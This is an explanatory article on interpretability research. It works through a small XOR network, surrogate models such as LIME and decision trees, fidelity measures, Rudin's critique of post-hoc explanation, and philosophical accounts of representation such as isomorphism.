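# When an interpretable model represents a neural network: the modelling relation in interpretability research

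## Neural networks, interpretable models and the question between them

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. It usually produces an interpretable model, a simpler object such as a short formula, a list of rules, or a diagram of a few components and their connections. People study this model to draw conclusions about the original network, called the target network. Whether those conclusions hold depends on what makes the simpler object a model of the network, and researchers do not agree on that.

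### What a neural network computes

A neural network consists of many small computing units. Each unit takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and adds one more number, the bias. It then passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. The result is the unit's activation. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, write the two steps as

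```
z = w1·x1 + … + wn·xn + b
a = f(z)
```

Perhaps the most common choice for f is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, f(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The units are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the data (pixel values, say, or numbers that encode words), the hidden layers turn activations into further activations, and the output layer produces the result. In a working network, a training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them to reduce the errors in the outputs on a set of examples.

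The following network is small enough to check on paper. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each of which is 0 or 1, then two hidden units and one output:

```
h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)
y  = h1 − 2·h2
```

The network has nine weights and biases in total, counting those that are zero. The user reads the output as 1 when y exceeds 0.5 and as 0 otherwise.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y | Output as read |
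|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the exclusive-or function (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. Jurafsky and Martin take the network from an earlier textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues and specify its weights instead of training them. (Jurafsky and Martin also apply a ReLU to the output unit, which doesn't change the output for these four inputs.) XOR is a textbook case because Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single thresholding unit cannot compute it. Such a unit divides the plane of possible inputs with a straight line, and no straight line separates (0, 1) and (1, 0) from (0, 0) and (1, 1). The hidden layer maps both (0, 1) and (1, 0) to the activations h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, so a single line can then separate them from the other two inputs.

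### Why the weights are not yet an explanation

A patient reader can see what each of the network's nine numbers contributes. The activation h2 is above zero only when both inputs are 1, and the output unit subtracts twice its value, so the network computes "either, but not both". Nobody can read a network with millions of weights in this way. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) pointed out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that anyone with a trained network has every weight and elementary operation, and can compute any internal value. The description is complete in that sense, but they knew of no one, themselves included, who could explain how such a network tells a cat from a dog except by pointing at the weights.

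Lillicrap and Kording attributed the difficulty of understanding neural networks to their size. Understanding, as far as anyone has achieved it, requires a compact description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough for unbeatable play. Nobody knows a comparably short set of rules for Go. Researchers who tried to compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, could not easily get below about 100,000 parameters, and Lillicrap and Kording doubted that people could understand even the compressed versions. They suspected that a short and accurate description of a network trained on a complex task might not exist, and recommended studying the learning rules instead.

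Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, describes the gap more exactly, using a scheme from the philosopher Kathleen Creel. A network's mathematical details are open to inspection, but the high-level rules that lead from inputs to outputs are hidden, and so is the way the weights carry out those rules. In the XOR network, the rule is "either, but not both", and the weights carry it out through the double subtraction of h2. An interpretable model is an attempt to supply the rules, the way the weights carry them out, or both, for a network in which they are not obvious.

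The pessimistic arguments of 2019 are strongest against a readable description of everything a network does. Much of the later work tries to describe only one behaviour on a restricted set of inputs. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), for example, defines a language model as a function on all strings of symbols and a task as a subset of those strings. The model's behaviour on that subset may have a short description even if its behaviour on all strings does not. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more optimistic, arguing in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. Researchers can only find out whether this is true of a given network by trying to extract them.

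### The kinds of interpretable model on offer

A surrogate is a readable model, such as a decision tree or a short list of rules, trained to reproduce the target network's outputs, with no claim about the network's internal steps. A circuit is a part of the network's computational graph that supposedly produces a given behaviour. The graph's nodes are the network's components, and its edges are the connections between them. An algorithm is a series of steps, stated in terms a person can follow, that the network supposedly carries out. A replacement model is a copy of the target network with some parts replaced by more readable ones.

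These objects look very different, but people use them in much the same way. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) says the purpose of a surrogate is to let the user reason with it directly instead of querying the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) similarly describes circuits, causal graphs and other forms of explanation as taking a question about the network and returning a predicted answer. It calls all of them surrogates, which is a wider use of the word than usual.

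Many experiments on circuits use a small language task called indirect object identification. A prompt names two people and then repeats one of the names, and the language model should continue with the other name. For example, it should continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary".

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used the task to study GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. On 100,000 prompts, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, although it gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on the same task, presumably because of stricter scoring or different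 prompts.

Wang and colleagues described both an algorithm and a circuit. The algorithm has three steps: find all the names so far, remove any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven groups, and the three main groups correspond to the three steps. A person could carry out the algorithm with pencil and paper, but the circuit is part of GPT-2 small and does not produce outputs on its own. To obtain outputs from it, the researchers ran the whole network and replaced the activations of the heads outside the circuit with averages. So even though a circuit seems to be simply a part of the network, researchers can compare the two only after deciding what to do with the rest of the network.

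### Three uses of the word "representation"

In the literature on neural networks the word "representation" has three uses, which are easy to run together.

The word "representation" can mean a pattern inside the network that stands for something outside it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defines a representation in this sense as an internal component whose function is to encode information about external things and so drive appropriate behaviour. The paper distinguishes the vehicle, which is the pattern, from the content, which is what the pattern is about. In the XOR network, the activation h2 is a vehicle, and its content is plausibly "both inputs are 1". Machine learning papers often use the word more loosely, for any intermediate activation.

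The word "feature" causes the same confusion. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, collects sentences from two influential papers. In some, features are parts of the network that weights connect, while in others they are parts of the picture, such as dog heads or the colour red.

A whole network can also represent something in the world, as a climate model represents the climate. Duede argues that trained networks do this because their inputs and outputs correspond to states of a real system, such as a person's height in centimetres. He finds no good general reason to believe that the hidden units and weights correspond to individual aspects of that system. In a linear regression, nearly every variable has a meaning in terms of the system being modelled. A deep network is closer to the lattice gas models that physicists have used for fluids,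 which have discrete time steps and a two-dimensional grid. These models capture the large-scale flow, but a physicist who treated the grid as a detailed picture of a fluid would draw false conclusions about what fluids consist of. Duede therefore regards networks as highly idealised models.

Finally, an interpretable model represents a network, which is the thing someone is trying to learn about. For example, a decision tree might imitate a network that sorts photographs of moles into harmless and malignant. The network is about moles, but the tree is about the network, so the tree can imitate the network perfectly even if the network is often wrong about moles. The tree is a worse model of the network if it correctly classifies a mole that the network gets wrong. Duede similarly distinguishes interpretations directed at the model (here, the network), which concern how it reaches its outputs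 and how it would respond to disturbance, from interpretations directed at the world. The question of what makes an interpretable model a model concerns its relation to the network. Claims about internal patterns can still matter to that question, since a circuit diagram may label h2 as "both inputs are 1", and the diagram can get that label right or wrong.

### What an account of the relation has to explain

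Philosophers of science have long studied the relation between a model and its target. Nguyen and Frigg (2022), in *Scientific Representation*, begin with a shipbuilder who has to fit the ocean liner SS Monterey with a new engine. The shipbuilder makes a scale model, drags it through a tank, measures the resistance of the water and converts the measurement into a claim about the full-sized ship. The conversion takes a good deal of fluid mechanics. Nguyen and Frigg separate the question of what makes the object in the tank represent the liner at all from the question of what makes it represent the liner accurately, and they set conditions on an answer to each. Most of the conditions carry over to networks without much change. (One that matters little is that an account should allow for models without a target, such as the model of a ship that no one ever built. An interpretable model always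 has a network as its target.)

An account of representation has to explain how anyone can learn about the network by studying something else. The name "GPT-2 small" refers to a network, but studying the name won't reveal how the network behaves. Someone using the rule "1 when exactly one input is 1", however, can predict the output of the XOR network without computing h1 or h2. Philosophers call this surrogative reasoning, which means drawing conclusions about one thing by reasoning about another that stands for it, and some think representation consists of nothing more. Even in this small case the reasoning includes a conversion, because the rule yields 0 or 1 while the network yields a number y, and a threshold of 0.5 connects them. The conversion becomes more elaborate in larger networks, and it can perform some of the computation that the user attributes to the network.

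The relation also has a direction, since the scale model represents the liner but is not represented by it. Nguyen and Frigg allow that two things may represent each other in special cases, and ask only that an account not make the relation symmetric in every case. Even that is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model is whatever agrees with its target, because agreement, like resemblance, is symmetric. The XOR rule and the network agree with each other on all four inputs. Both also agree with a staircase lamp that is lit when exactly one of its two switches is up, but nobody would call the lamp a model of the network unless someone had decided to use it as one.

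A model can be wrong and still be a model of its target. Nguyen and Frigg imagine a shipbuilder who has no measurements of the liner and uses an empty barrel in its place. The barrel has the wrong shape, so it represents the ship badly, but it still represents the ship. Similarly, someone might explain the XOR network with the rule "1 when at least one input is 1", which fails on the input (1, 1). If that failure meant that the rule was never about the network, nobody could criticise it as a false explanation of the network. An account that equates being a model with matching the network therefore needs a separate way to say which network a failed model is a model of.

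Good models differ from bad ones in accuracy, which is a matter of degree and depends on the model's purpose. The mistaken rule is right on three inputs out of four. An architect's model with an error of five millimetres is extremely accurate, but a model of a molecule with the same error is useless. For the XOR network, the rule "check whether x1 and x2 differ" gives the right output on all four inputs, so a user who cares only about outputs needs nothing better. But the network adds x1 and x2 and never compares them, so the rule would mislead anyone who wanted to know what the hidden layer holds, or what would happen if an engineer set h2 to zero.

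*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this dependence explicit. The researcher first chooses a set of questions about the network and a distribution over them, which determines how much each question counts. An explanation's overall error is its expected error on a question drawn from that distribution, and the best explanation is the one of the permitted form with the smallest overall error. A different set of questions may therefore have a different best explanation.

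Researchers disagree about how much room this leaves for a single correct explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that the fit between an explanation and a network is well defined, because the explanation exists in the network and can be found there. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one privileged division into parts, and would judge a proposed division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention in a given line of research. The two positions are partly compatible, since one can accept a well-defined measure of fit for each set of questions and still deny that any one set is the right one to ask.

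## Matching outputs: surrogate models and useful falsehoods

An interpretable model must at least give the same outputs as the target network, and this is the only requirement for a surrogate. Users can check it without looking inside the network, so they can build a surrogate even of a commercial system whose weights are secret, provided they can submit inputs and see the outputs.

### Fidelity

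The degree of agreement in outputs is the surrogate's fidelity. It has no definite value until someone decides which inputs count and how much, that is, until someone chooses a probability distribution D over inputs. If the network f and the surrogate g both output labels, such as 0 and 1, then

```
fidelity of g to f on D = probability that g(x) = f(x), for x drawn from D
```

If the outputs are numbers, exact agreement is too much to ask, and a common measure is the share of the variance in the network's outputs that the surrogate explains:

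```
R² = 1 − (mean of (f(x) − g(x))²) / (variance of f(x)),   for x drawn from D
```

R² is 1 when the surrogate always gives the network's output, and 0 when it does no better than always guessing the network's average output. Fidelity compares the surrogate with the network, whereas accuracy compares either of them with the truth. Two yes-or-no classifiers that are each right on 90% of inputs can disagree on 20% of them, if they make their mistakes on different inputs.

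The XOR network shows how little fidelity requires. Let D give each of the four inputs a probability of 1/4. The formula (x1 − x2)² yields 0, 1, 1 and 0 on these inputs, exactly the network's values of y, so its fidelity is 100% and its R² is 1. But like the rule "check whether x1 and x2 differ", the formula compares the inputs, which the network never does, and nothing in it corresponds to h1 or h2. (Agreement between intermediate steps is explanatory faithfulness, a separate and stricter requirement.)

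A linear formula, a + b1·x1 + b2·x2, is easier to read but fits far worse. The network's output averages 0.5 whether x1 is 0 or 1, and likewise for x2. The best-fitting b1 and b2 are therefore both zero, which leaves the constant 0.5 and an R² of 0. Someone who read the two zeros as a description of the network would conclude that neither input matters, although changing either one always flips the output.

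### A surrogate for one input: LIME

A formula that does not match a network across all inputs may still match it near one of them. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced a method based on this idea, called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME explains a single output, such as why a network labelled a photograph "Labrador". It is "model-agnostic" because it treats its target as a black box and so works on any classifier.

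The program first perturbs the input. It divides the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, writes down a 1 for each patch, and makes thousands of variants by changing some of the ones to zeros, which means greying out those patches. Next it queries the network, recording the probability of "Labrador" for every variant. It then weights the variants, so that those close to the original photograph count for more. Finally it fits a linear formula g to the recorded probabilities by making this sum as small as possible:

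```
sum over variants z of  π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²
where  π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)
```

Here x is the original photograph, z′ is the list of ones and zeros that describes the variant z, D(x, z) is the distance between the two pictures, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. To keep g readable, the user also caps the number of patches with non-zero coefficients, for instance at ten. The explanation displayed is the photograph with only the patches that count in favour of "Labrador" visible.

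The XOR network is small enough to do this by hand. Take the input (1, 1), for which the network's output is 0. Switching inputs off gives the variants (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), with outputs 1, 1 and 0. Suppose each input switched off halves the weight, so that the original counts 1, its two neighbours 1/2 each and (0, 0) only 1/4. The best linear formula is then roughly

```
g = 0.89 − 0.33·x1 − 0.33·x2
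```

According to this formula, each input lowers the predicted output. This is correct near (1, 1), where switching off either input changes the network's output from 0 to 1, but wrong at (0, 0), where g is 0.89 and the network's output is 0.

The weighted R² of this fit is only 0.2. If switching off each input cuts the weight to a tenth instead of a half, both coefficients become −0.82 and R² rises to 0.80. The network and the input are the same in both cases, and only σ differs. A user who sees only the coefficients cannot tell that they depend on σ.

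Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the target is highly non-linear even close to the input, and they recommended estimating the fit and showing it to the user. A selection of patches also cannot explain a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone belongs to the whole picture. They considered the method fairly robust to random sampling, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) counts that sampling among the sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations that users should not overlook.

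There is some evidence that LIME finds what a classifier relies on. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words to classify each product review. They could read those words directly from the classifiers, and LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of them. This tests more than whether outputs match, but the classifiers were simple enough to understand without LIME, so the figure may not hold for a deep network.

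In another experiment they deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten of its predictions, ten trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing LIME's explanations, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. A rough local formula was enough here because the students only needed to learn which part of the picture the classifier responded to.

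### A surrogate for the whole network: decision trees

A global surrogate is one readable model, often a decision tree, that covers all the inputs in D. To build a tree, a researcher draws many inputs, runs the network on them and trains the tree on the network's outputs, including the wrong ones. The usual training algorithm works from the top down. It finds the yes-or-no question about a single input feature that best separates the network's 0s from its 1s, splits the inputs accordingly, and repeats this within each group until each group contains only 0s or only 1s, or the tree reaches a size limit.

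XOR is awkward for this procedure too. Splitting the four inputs by x1 leaves two groups that each contain one 0 and one 1, so it doesn't help predict the output, and neither does splitting by x2. A program that stops when no split helps would stop at once. If it has to make two splits in a row, it finds a perfect tree, which outputs x2 when x1 is 0 and the opposite of x2 when x1 is 1. Like the formula (x1 − x2)², this tree has 100% fidelity on the four inputs, but its steps differ from both the formula's and the network's.

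Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, discusses a decision tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from a random forest, a black box in which many decision trees vote on the answer. The forest classified patients as at high or low risk of type 2 diabetes from their medications, diagnoses and demographic details. The tree performed worse than the forest, but people in a user study answered more questions about high-risk groups correctly with the tree than with a list of rules. A patient could see from the tree, for example, that lower cholesterol combined with less smoking makes a considerable difference to the classification.

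Páez prefers global surrogates to local ones because they let readers work out what would happen in cases nobody has tried. A decision tree shows how the features work together, whereas someone who changes one input at a time learns only a series of separate correlations.

Some of his other examples are less clearly surrogates. Jung and colleagues made a checklist that uses only age and previous failures to appear in court to decide which defendants to release before trial. Its decisions were as good as those of random forests with 64 features. But the checklist could be as accurate as a forest and still disagree with it about many individual defendants. It could then replace the forest well but would be a poor model of it.

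### What happens on new inputs

All of these measurements depend on D. The XOR network also accepts values between 0 and 1. For the input (0.5, 0.5), it outputs 1, while (x1 − x2)² is 0. The table compares the four surrogates with the network, first on the four original inputs and then on inputs spread evenly over the square with those four as corners. For both the network and the surrogates, an output above 0.5 counts as 1. The tree tests whether x1 and x2 each exceed 0.5.

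| Surrogate | Fidelity on the four inputs | Fidelity on the whole square |
|---|---|---|
| (x1 − x2)² | 100% | 34% |
| Two-question tree | 100% | 75% |
| LIME's formula for (1, 1), first version | 75% | 65% |
| Best linear fit, constant 0.5 | 50% | 25% |

The formula with a perfect score on the original inputs agrees with the network on only a third of the square, less than the rough formula from LIME. Nobody could have predicted this from the first column. High fidelity on one distribution limits the errors on a similar one. If no input is more than c times as likely under the new distribution as under the old, the rate of disagreement can grow at most c-fold. There is no such limit for inputs that had zero probability under the old distribution.

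The same thing can happen in trained networks. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers (GPT-2's type of network) on 200,000 strings of correctly nested brackets, with up to 20 kinds of bracket nested at most ten deep. They tested whether the networks could supply the right closing bracket when the matching opening bracket was at least ten positions back. The networks were perfect on arrangements of brackets they had seen before and nearly perfect on new arrangements. On strings with deeper nesting than in training, they were right about 75% of the time.

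These networks had two layers with one attention head each. The first layer appeared to compute how deeply nested each position was, and the second used that depth to find the most recent unmatched bracket. An attention head searches by comparing a list of numbers at the current position, called the query, with a list at each earlier position, called the key.

Friedman and colleagues simplified the second head in three ways. The first kept only the few directions along which keys and queries varied most. The second sorted keys and queries into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster. The third left keys and queries alone and made the head attend only to its single best match. Only the first two depend on data, because the researchers calculated the directions and clusters from 1,000 training strings. Each simplified network is a copy of the original with one part altered,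 so it retains more of the original than a decision tree would. The researchers could still ask how often the copy makes the same prediction as the original, which is the basic question of fidelity.

The copy, with keys and queries cut from 32 dimensions to four, made the same prediction as the original almost 100% of the time on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, the copy often went wrong, while the original was still almost perfect. Anyone who had studied only the copy would have underestimated the network. The errors suggest that the copy retained a coarse feature, whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but lost some of the finer information about depth. The coarse feature was usually enough on familiar arrangements.

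Restricting the head to its best match had the opposite effect. That copy stayed faithful to the original on both familiar and new arrangements, but it did slightly better on deeper nesting, so a researcher relying on it would have overestimated the network. A simplified model can therefore be faithful on one kind of unfamiliar data but not on another.

The researchers then tested larger networks, with four layers of four heads, that they had trained on Java to predict the next character of a program. They simplified one head at a time, and the simplified copies agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was widest where the network had to repeat a word from earlier in the program. On such words, simplifying a single head reduced agreement to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in one of the other languages.

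Friedman and colleagues found no such gap on Java programs with deeper nesting. They also tested networks on turning short instructions into commands, and found no gap when a familiar verb appeared in new combinations and a small one when the sequences were longer than in training. The networks were tiny by current standards, and the researchers altered only one component at a time, so the size of the gap in a large language model is an open question.

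Later work supports one of their explanations: simplification keeps the features that account for most of the variance, and these need not be the ones that matter on harder inputs. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, studied a small network that had learned one easy and one hard feature of its inputs. When they kept only the two directions of greatest variance in its activations, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. A two-dimensional plot of the activations would therefore give a researcher no sign that the network had learned the hard feature.

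### Rudin's charge

These results concern whether a surrogate's outputs can be trusted. A more basic objection is that a surrogate with the right outputs explains nothing about the network if it computes them differently. Rudin (2018) raises both objections in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*.

She writes that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong", because an explanation completely faithful to what the original computes would equal the original, and nobody would need the original any more. This argument conflates matching a network's outputs with matching its internal workings. The formula (x1 − x2)² has perfect fidelity to the XOR network's outputs on the four inputs, but it isn't that network and doesn't resemble it inside. Her practical point still holds, because someone with a readable formula that is right on every input of interest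 could throw the network away. Nobody has such a formula for a network that recognises photographs, so any readable surrogate for one will be wrong somewhere.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) defends surrogates and similar methods but concedes that finding explanations that are both readable and faithful is typically NP-hard or worse, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

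Rudin then considers a surrogate that agrees with its target 90% of the time. A tenth of its explanations are wrong, so, Rudin argues, a user cannot trust them and therefore cannot trust the black box either. This seems too strong, since people rely on many rules with known exceptions. Trust should depend on whether the user can tell which tenth is wrong. The bracket experiments are a bad case because the errors were concentrated in unfamiliar strings, where a user would most want to predict what the network will do.

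Rudin's second complaint is that a surrogate may work differently from the model it imitates. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin objects that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlations with age and criminal history. Because of those correlations, a model that uses race can predict the scores fairly well even if COMPAS never receives race as an input. She proposes calling such models "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

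The COMPAS case shows that high fidelity doesn't establish which features the target uses. When two features rise and fall together throughout D, a surrogate can use either one and agree with the target equally well. A researcher with access to the system can often separate their effects by changing one feature and holding the other fixed, as LIME does when it greys out one patch of a photograph and leaves the next. But the altered inputs are unnatural. Photographs with grey patches may be as unfamiliar to a network as deeply nested brackets were to the small transformers, and its response to them may be a poor guide to its response to ordinary photographs.

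### Are surrogates idealised models?

The rationalisation objection combines the two complaints, that surrogates compute something different from the network and that they match its outputs imperfectly. According to the objection, a model with both defects probably gives no significant understanding of its target, so surrogates offer rationalisations, much as people invent respectable reasons for what they have already done.

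Defenders of surrogates can accept both defects but deny that they rule out understanding, because celebrated scientific models have them too. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure and volume of a gas to its quantity and temperature. It treats the molecules as if they did not attract each other and took up almost no space. No gas is like that, and the law's predictions are roughly right only under certain conditions. The van der Waals equation corrects for molecular interactions and is more accurate, but it is harder to use. Students who learn the simpler law still understand something about gases. Its falsehoods are idealisations, which are deliberate misdescriptions that help the user understand.

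The argument from science has two steps. The first is that idealised scientific models give real understanding although they misdescribe their targets. The second is that surrogates misdescribe networks in a relevantly similar way.

Since any error can make a model simpler, the second step needs a way to tell an idealisation from a mistake. Defenders say that idealisations do three things in models that are also reasonably accurate. They make the model simple enough to grasp. They show which factors make no difference, as the ideal gas law does by setting the forces between molecules to zero. And they isolate one pattern among many. For example, to explain why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours, biologists use a model in which the population is infinite and reproduces asexually, because these fictions bring out the long-run advantage of returning favours. LIME appears to do all three. Its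 formula is linear, it gives unimportant features a coefficient of zero, and it considers only small changes to one input, which are often the changes a rejected loan applicant wants to know about.

The flagging is the weakest part of the comparison. Physicists have independent grounds for thinking that the forces between molecules matter little in a thin gas. LIME's user often has only the zero, which may mean that the feature makes no difference, but may also mean that the formula had reached its limit of ten features or that opposite effects cancelled out. In the best linear fit to the XOR network, both coefficients are zero though both inputs are decisive. The R² of 0 shows that this fit has failed, and defenders could fairly reply that so poor a fit was never a candidate for an idealisation. A rule that mentions race and predicts the scores well is harder to dismiss. It is simple, fits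 the data and singles out a pattern, but if the system never uses race, the rule is wrong about what makes the difference.

Some philosophers reject the first step. Páez reports that Jonathan Kvanvig and others require understanding to rest on representations that are mostly true, and that Kvanvig thinks idealised models give understanding only "in an honorific sense". On this view, even an exact likeness to the ideal gas law would not show that surrogates give understanding. Others, such as Catherine Elgin, hold that a model need only be true enough for its purpose, and Páez agrees with them.

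He disputes the second step instead. In science, a toy model and a full-scale model share a target, some phenomenon in the world. A surrogate's target is itself a model. Páez argues that this keeps surrogates out of both of the usual categories of idealisation. Galilean idealisations are simplifications that scientists adopt because the full problem is too hard to calculate, and that they hope to remove as their methods improve. Removing all the simplifications from a surrogate would produce the network again, the very thing it was meant to explain. (In physics this danger doesn't arise, since even a perfect description of a gas is not a gas. A network is a mathematical function, and a perfect description of a function can do the function's work.)

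Aristotelian idealisations strip away everything except the factors that make a difference. Páez denies that surrogates do this, because many surrogates with different features can perform equally well and there is no known ground truth to choose between them. This argument is less convincing. The passage he quotes in support, from Letham and colleagues, is about models that predict the same data equally well, and such models need not describe any one network. For a given network, there are facts about which features make a difference, and researchers can look for them by changing the features and observing the output. Agreement on a fixed set of inputs may be too weak a test to establish those facts.

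Páez accepts the defenders' conclusion but rejects their argument for it. He still thinks surrogates are useful as tools that give understanding, provided that they approximate the network reasonably well and that studies show their intended users can reason with them.

Defenders of surrogates must also say what evidence should persuade us that a particular falsehood is harmless. They answer that surrogates, like other scientific models, earn trust through predictive success and other virtues, and they admit that current methods often fall short of this standard. LIME and SHAP, another method for scoring features, can name different features as the most important for the same output. Oh cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that popular methods of this kind, including SHAP, can fail to do better than random guessing when used to infer how a network behaves. Methods designed for a specific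 question did much better.

In her work on "link uncertainty", as Oh summarises it, the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that an opaque model can still help people understand a phenomenon if enough scientific evidence connects the two. Without that evidence, the model shows only how the phenomenon might work. Sullivan was writing about the link between a network and the world, but it makes sense to require such evidence for the link between a surrogate and a network too. A tree that agrees with the network on recorded cases shows one way the outputs could come about. To claim that the network relies on the features in the tree, a researcher needs evidence about those features, for example from changing them one at a time.

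Oh argues that in scientific work, an explanation's relation to the natural phenomenon matters most, and that an approximate explanation can be justified if it suggests hypotheses for scientists to test. This is a reasonable defence of surrogates as tools for discovery. A biologist whose surrogate suggests a new disease marker can confirm the marker in the laboratory, whether or not the network used it. But because the confirmation doesn't depend on what the network used, it is evidence about the disease and leaves open whether the surrogate was right about the network.

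Philosophers of science are still debating this, including Knoks and Raleigh (2025) in *Skepticism about Post-hoc Explainability and Idealized Models*, published in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*. Both sides can agree that we cannot use a surrogate to answer some questions, however well it fits, such as whether the XOR network adds or subtracts its inputs.

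## Matching internal states: maps and diagrams that commute

The formula (x1 − x2)² gives the same outputs as the XOR network on the four inputs but computes them differently. A stricter test of a model would compare its intermediate steps with the network's. The steps will rarely be identical, because a readable model has fewer variables and simpler values, so the comparison needs a rule for translating the network's activations into the model's terms. Philosophers of science have debated such comparisons for decades, usually in terms of shared structure.

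### Isomorphism and its weaker relatives

A structure, in this sense, is a collection of objects of any kind, together with the relations between them. Nguyen and Frigg give the example of a grandfather, his daughter and her son, with the relation "is a descendant of". Three books of different lengths, with the relation "has fewer pages than", form the same structure. If the son is paired with the shortest book, the daughter with the middle one and the grandfather with the longest, then one person is a descendant of another exactly when the first person's book has fewer pages than the second's. This pairing is an isomorphism, meaning that it pairs each object in either structure with exactly one in the other and preserves every relation in both directions.

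The structural approach to scientific representation goes back to Patrick Suppes in the 1960s and Bas van Fraassen in 1980, who used isomorphism to describe the fit between a theory's models and the phenomena. Most models leave things out, so few are isomorphic to the phenomena, and later structuralists turned to weaker maps.

A homomorphism may send several objects to the same one, as long as it preserves the relations. For example, one homomorphism replaces each whole number with "even" or "odd". Adding 3 and 4 gives 7, which is odd. Replacing the numbers first gives "odd plus even", which is also odd, and the two orders give the same result for every pair of whole numbers. The map loses a lot of information, because nobody can recover 7 from "odd", but it preserves addition. Andreas Bartels defended an account of representation based on homomorphism in 2006.

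Newton da Costa, Steven French and others proposed partial isomorphism to allow for incomplete knowledge. They divide pairs of objects into those that stand in a relation, those that do not, and those for which this is left open. Suppose that in a chess tournament Ada has beaten Ben, Ben has beaten Cem, and Ada and Cem have yet to play. A second tournament with the same two results and the same missing game is partially isomorphic to the first. The correspondence preserves the known results without implying a result for the third game.

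### Suárez's objections

In *Scientific Representation: Against Similarity and Isomorphism*, Mauricio Suárez (2003) distinguishes the means of representation from its constituents. The means are the relations people use to draw conclusions about the target. The constituents are whatever makes something a representation of the target. Suárez accepts that isomorphism is a common, though not universal, means of representation, but denies that it is a constituent.

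One of his arguments is that isomorphism has logical properties that representation lacks. Isomorphism is symmetric, and it also holds between everything and itself, though hardly anything represents itself. It is transitive too, so if A is isomorphic to B and B to C, then A is isomorphic to C. But a sketch of the model ship in the towing tank represents the model, and need not represent the liner that the model stands for.

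Another argument concerns misrepresentation, which comes in two kinds. First, a model can be inaccurate, and an account that requires a perfect match would not count it as a model at all. Second, people can be wrong about what a representation is of. Suárez imagines a friend dressed up to look like Velázquez's portrait of Pope Innocent X. Someone who takes the painting for a portrait of the friend is mistaken, however good the likeness, and an account based on likeness alone cannot explain why.

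He also argues that a structural match is neither sufficient nor necessary for representation. Nguyen and Frigg show that it isn't sufficient with Hilary Putnam's story of an ant whose track in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has never heard of Churchill, and its track doesn't represent him. To show that a match isn't necessary, they point to the colours on the London Underground map. A traveller who wants the Victoria line follows the light blue one. Nothing about the Victoria line resembles light blue, so the traveller has to know the convention that links them.

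### What structuralists reply

Weaker maps avoid some of these problems. Homomorphism need not be symmetric, since the whole numbers map onto the two parities but not the reverse. It also lets a model omit features of its target. But every structure still has a homomorphism to itself, and applying two homomorphisms in sequence still gives a homomorphism. Nguyen and Frigg add that weaker maps do not fully solve the problem of misrepresentation. If a model can represent a feature only through a map that preserves it, the model can omit features but cannot misrepresent them.

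A better reply is that nothing represents anything unless someone uses it, makes it or takes it to do so, as van Fraassen himself held by 2008. In the version Nguyen and Frigg discuss, a model represents a target when a user proposes that the two share certain features, and it does so accurately if the proposal is true. This allows for misrepresentation, because a proposal can be false. It also removes the problem of the ant's track, because the ant proposed nothing. Ghins, in *The structural view of representation*, similarly describes representation as an action that involves a user, a context, a target and a transfer of structure. He holds that an isomorphism or homomorphism is necessary for the action to succeed, but not sufficient.

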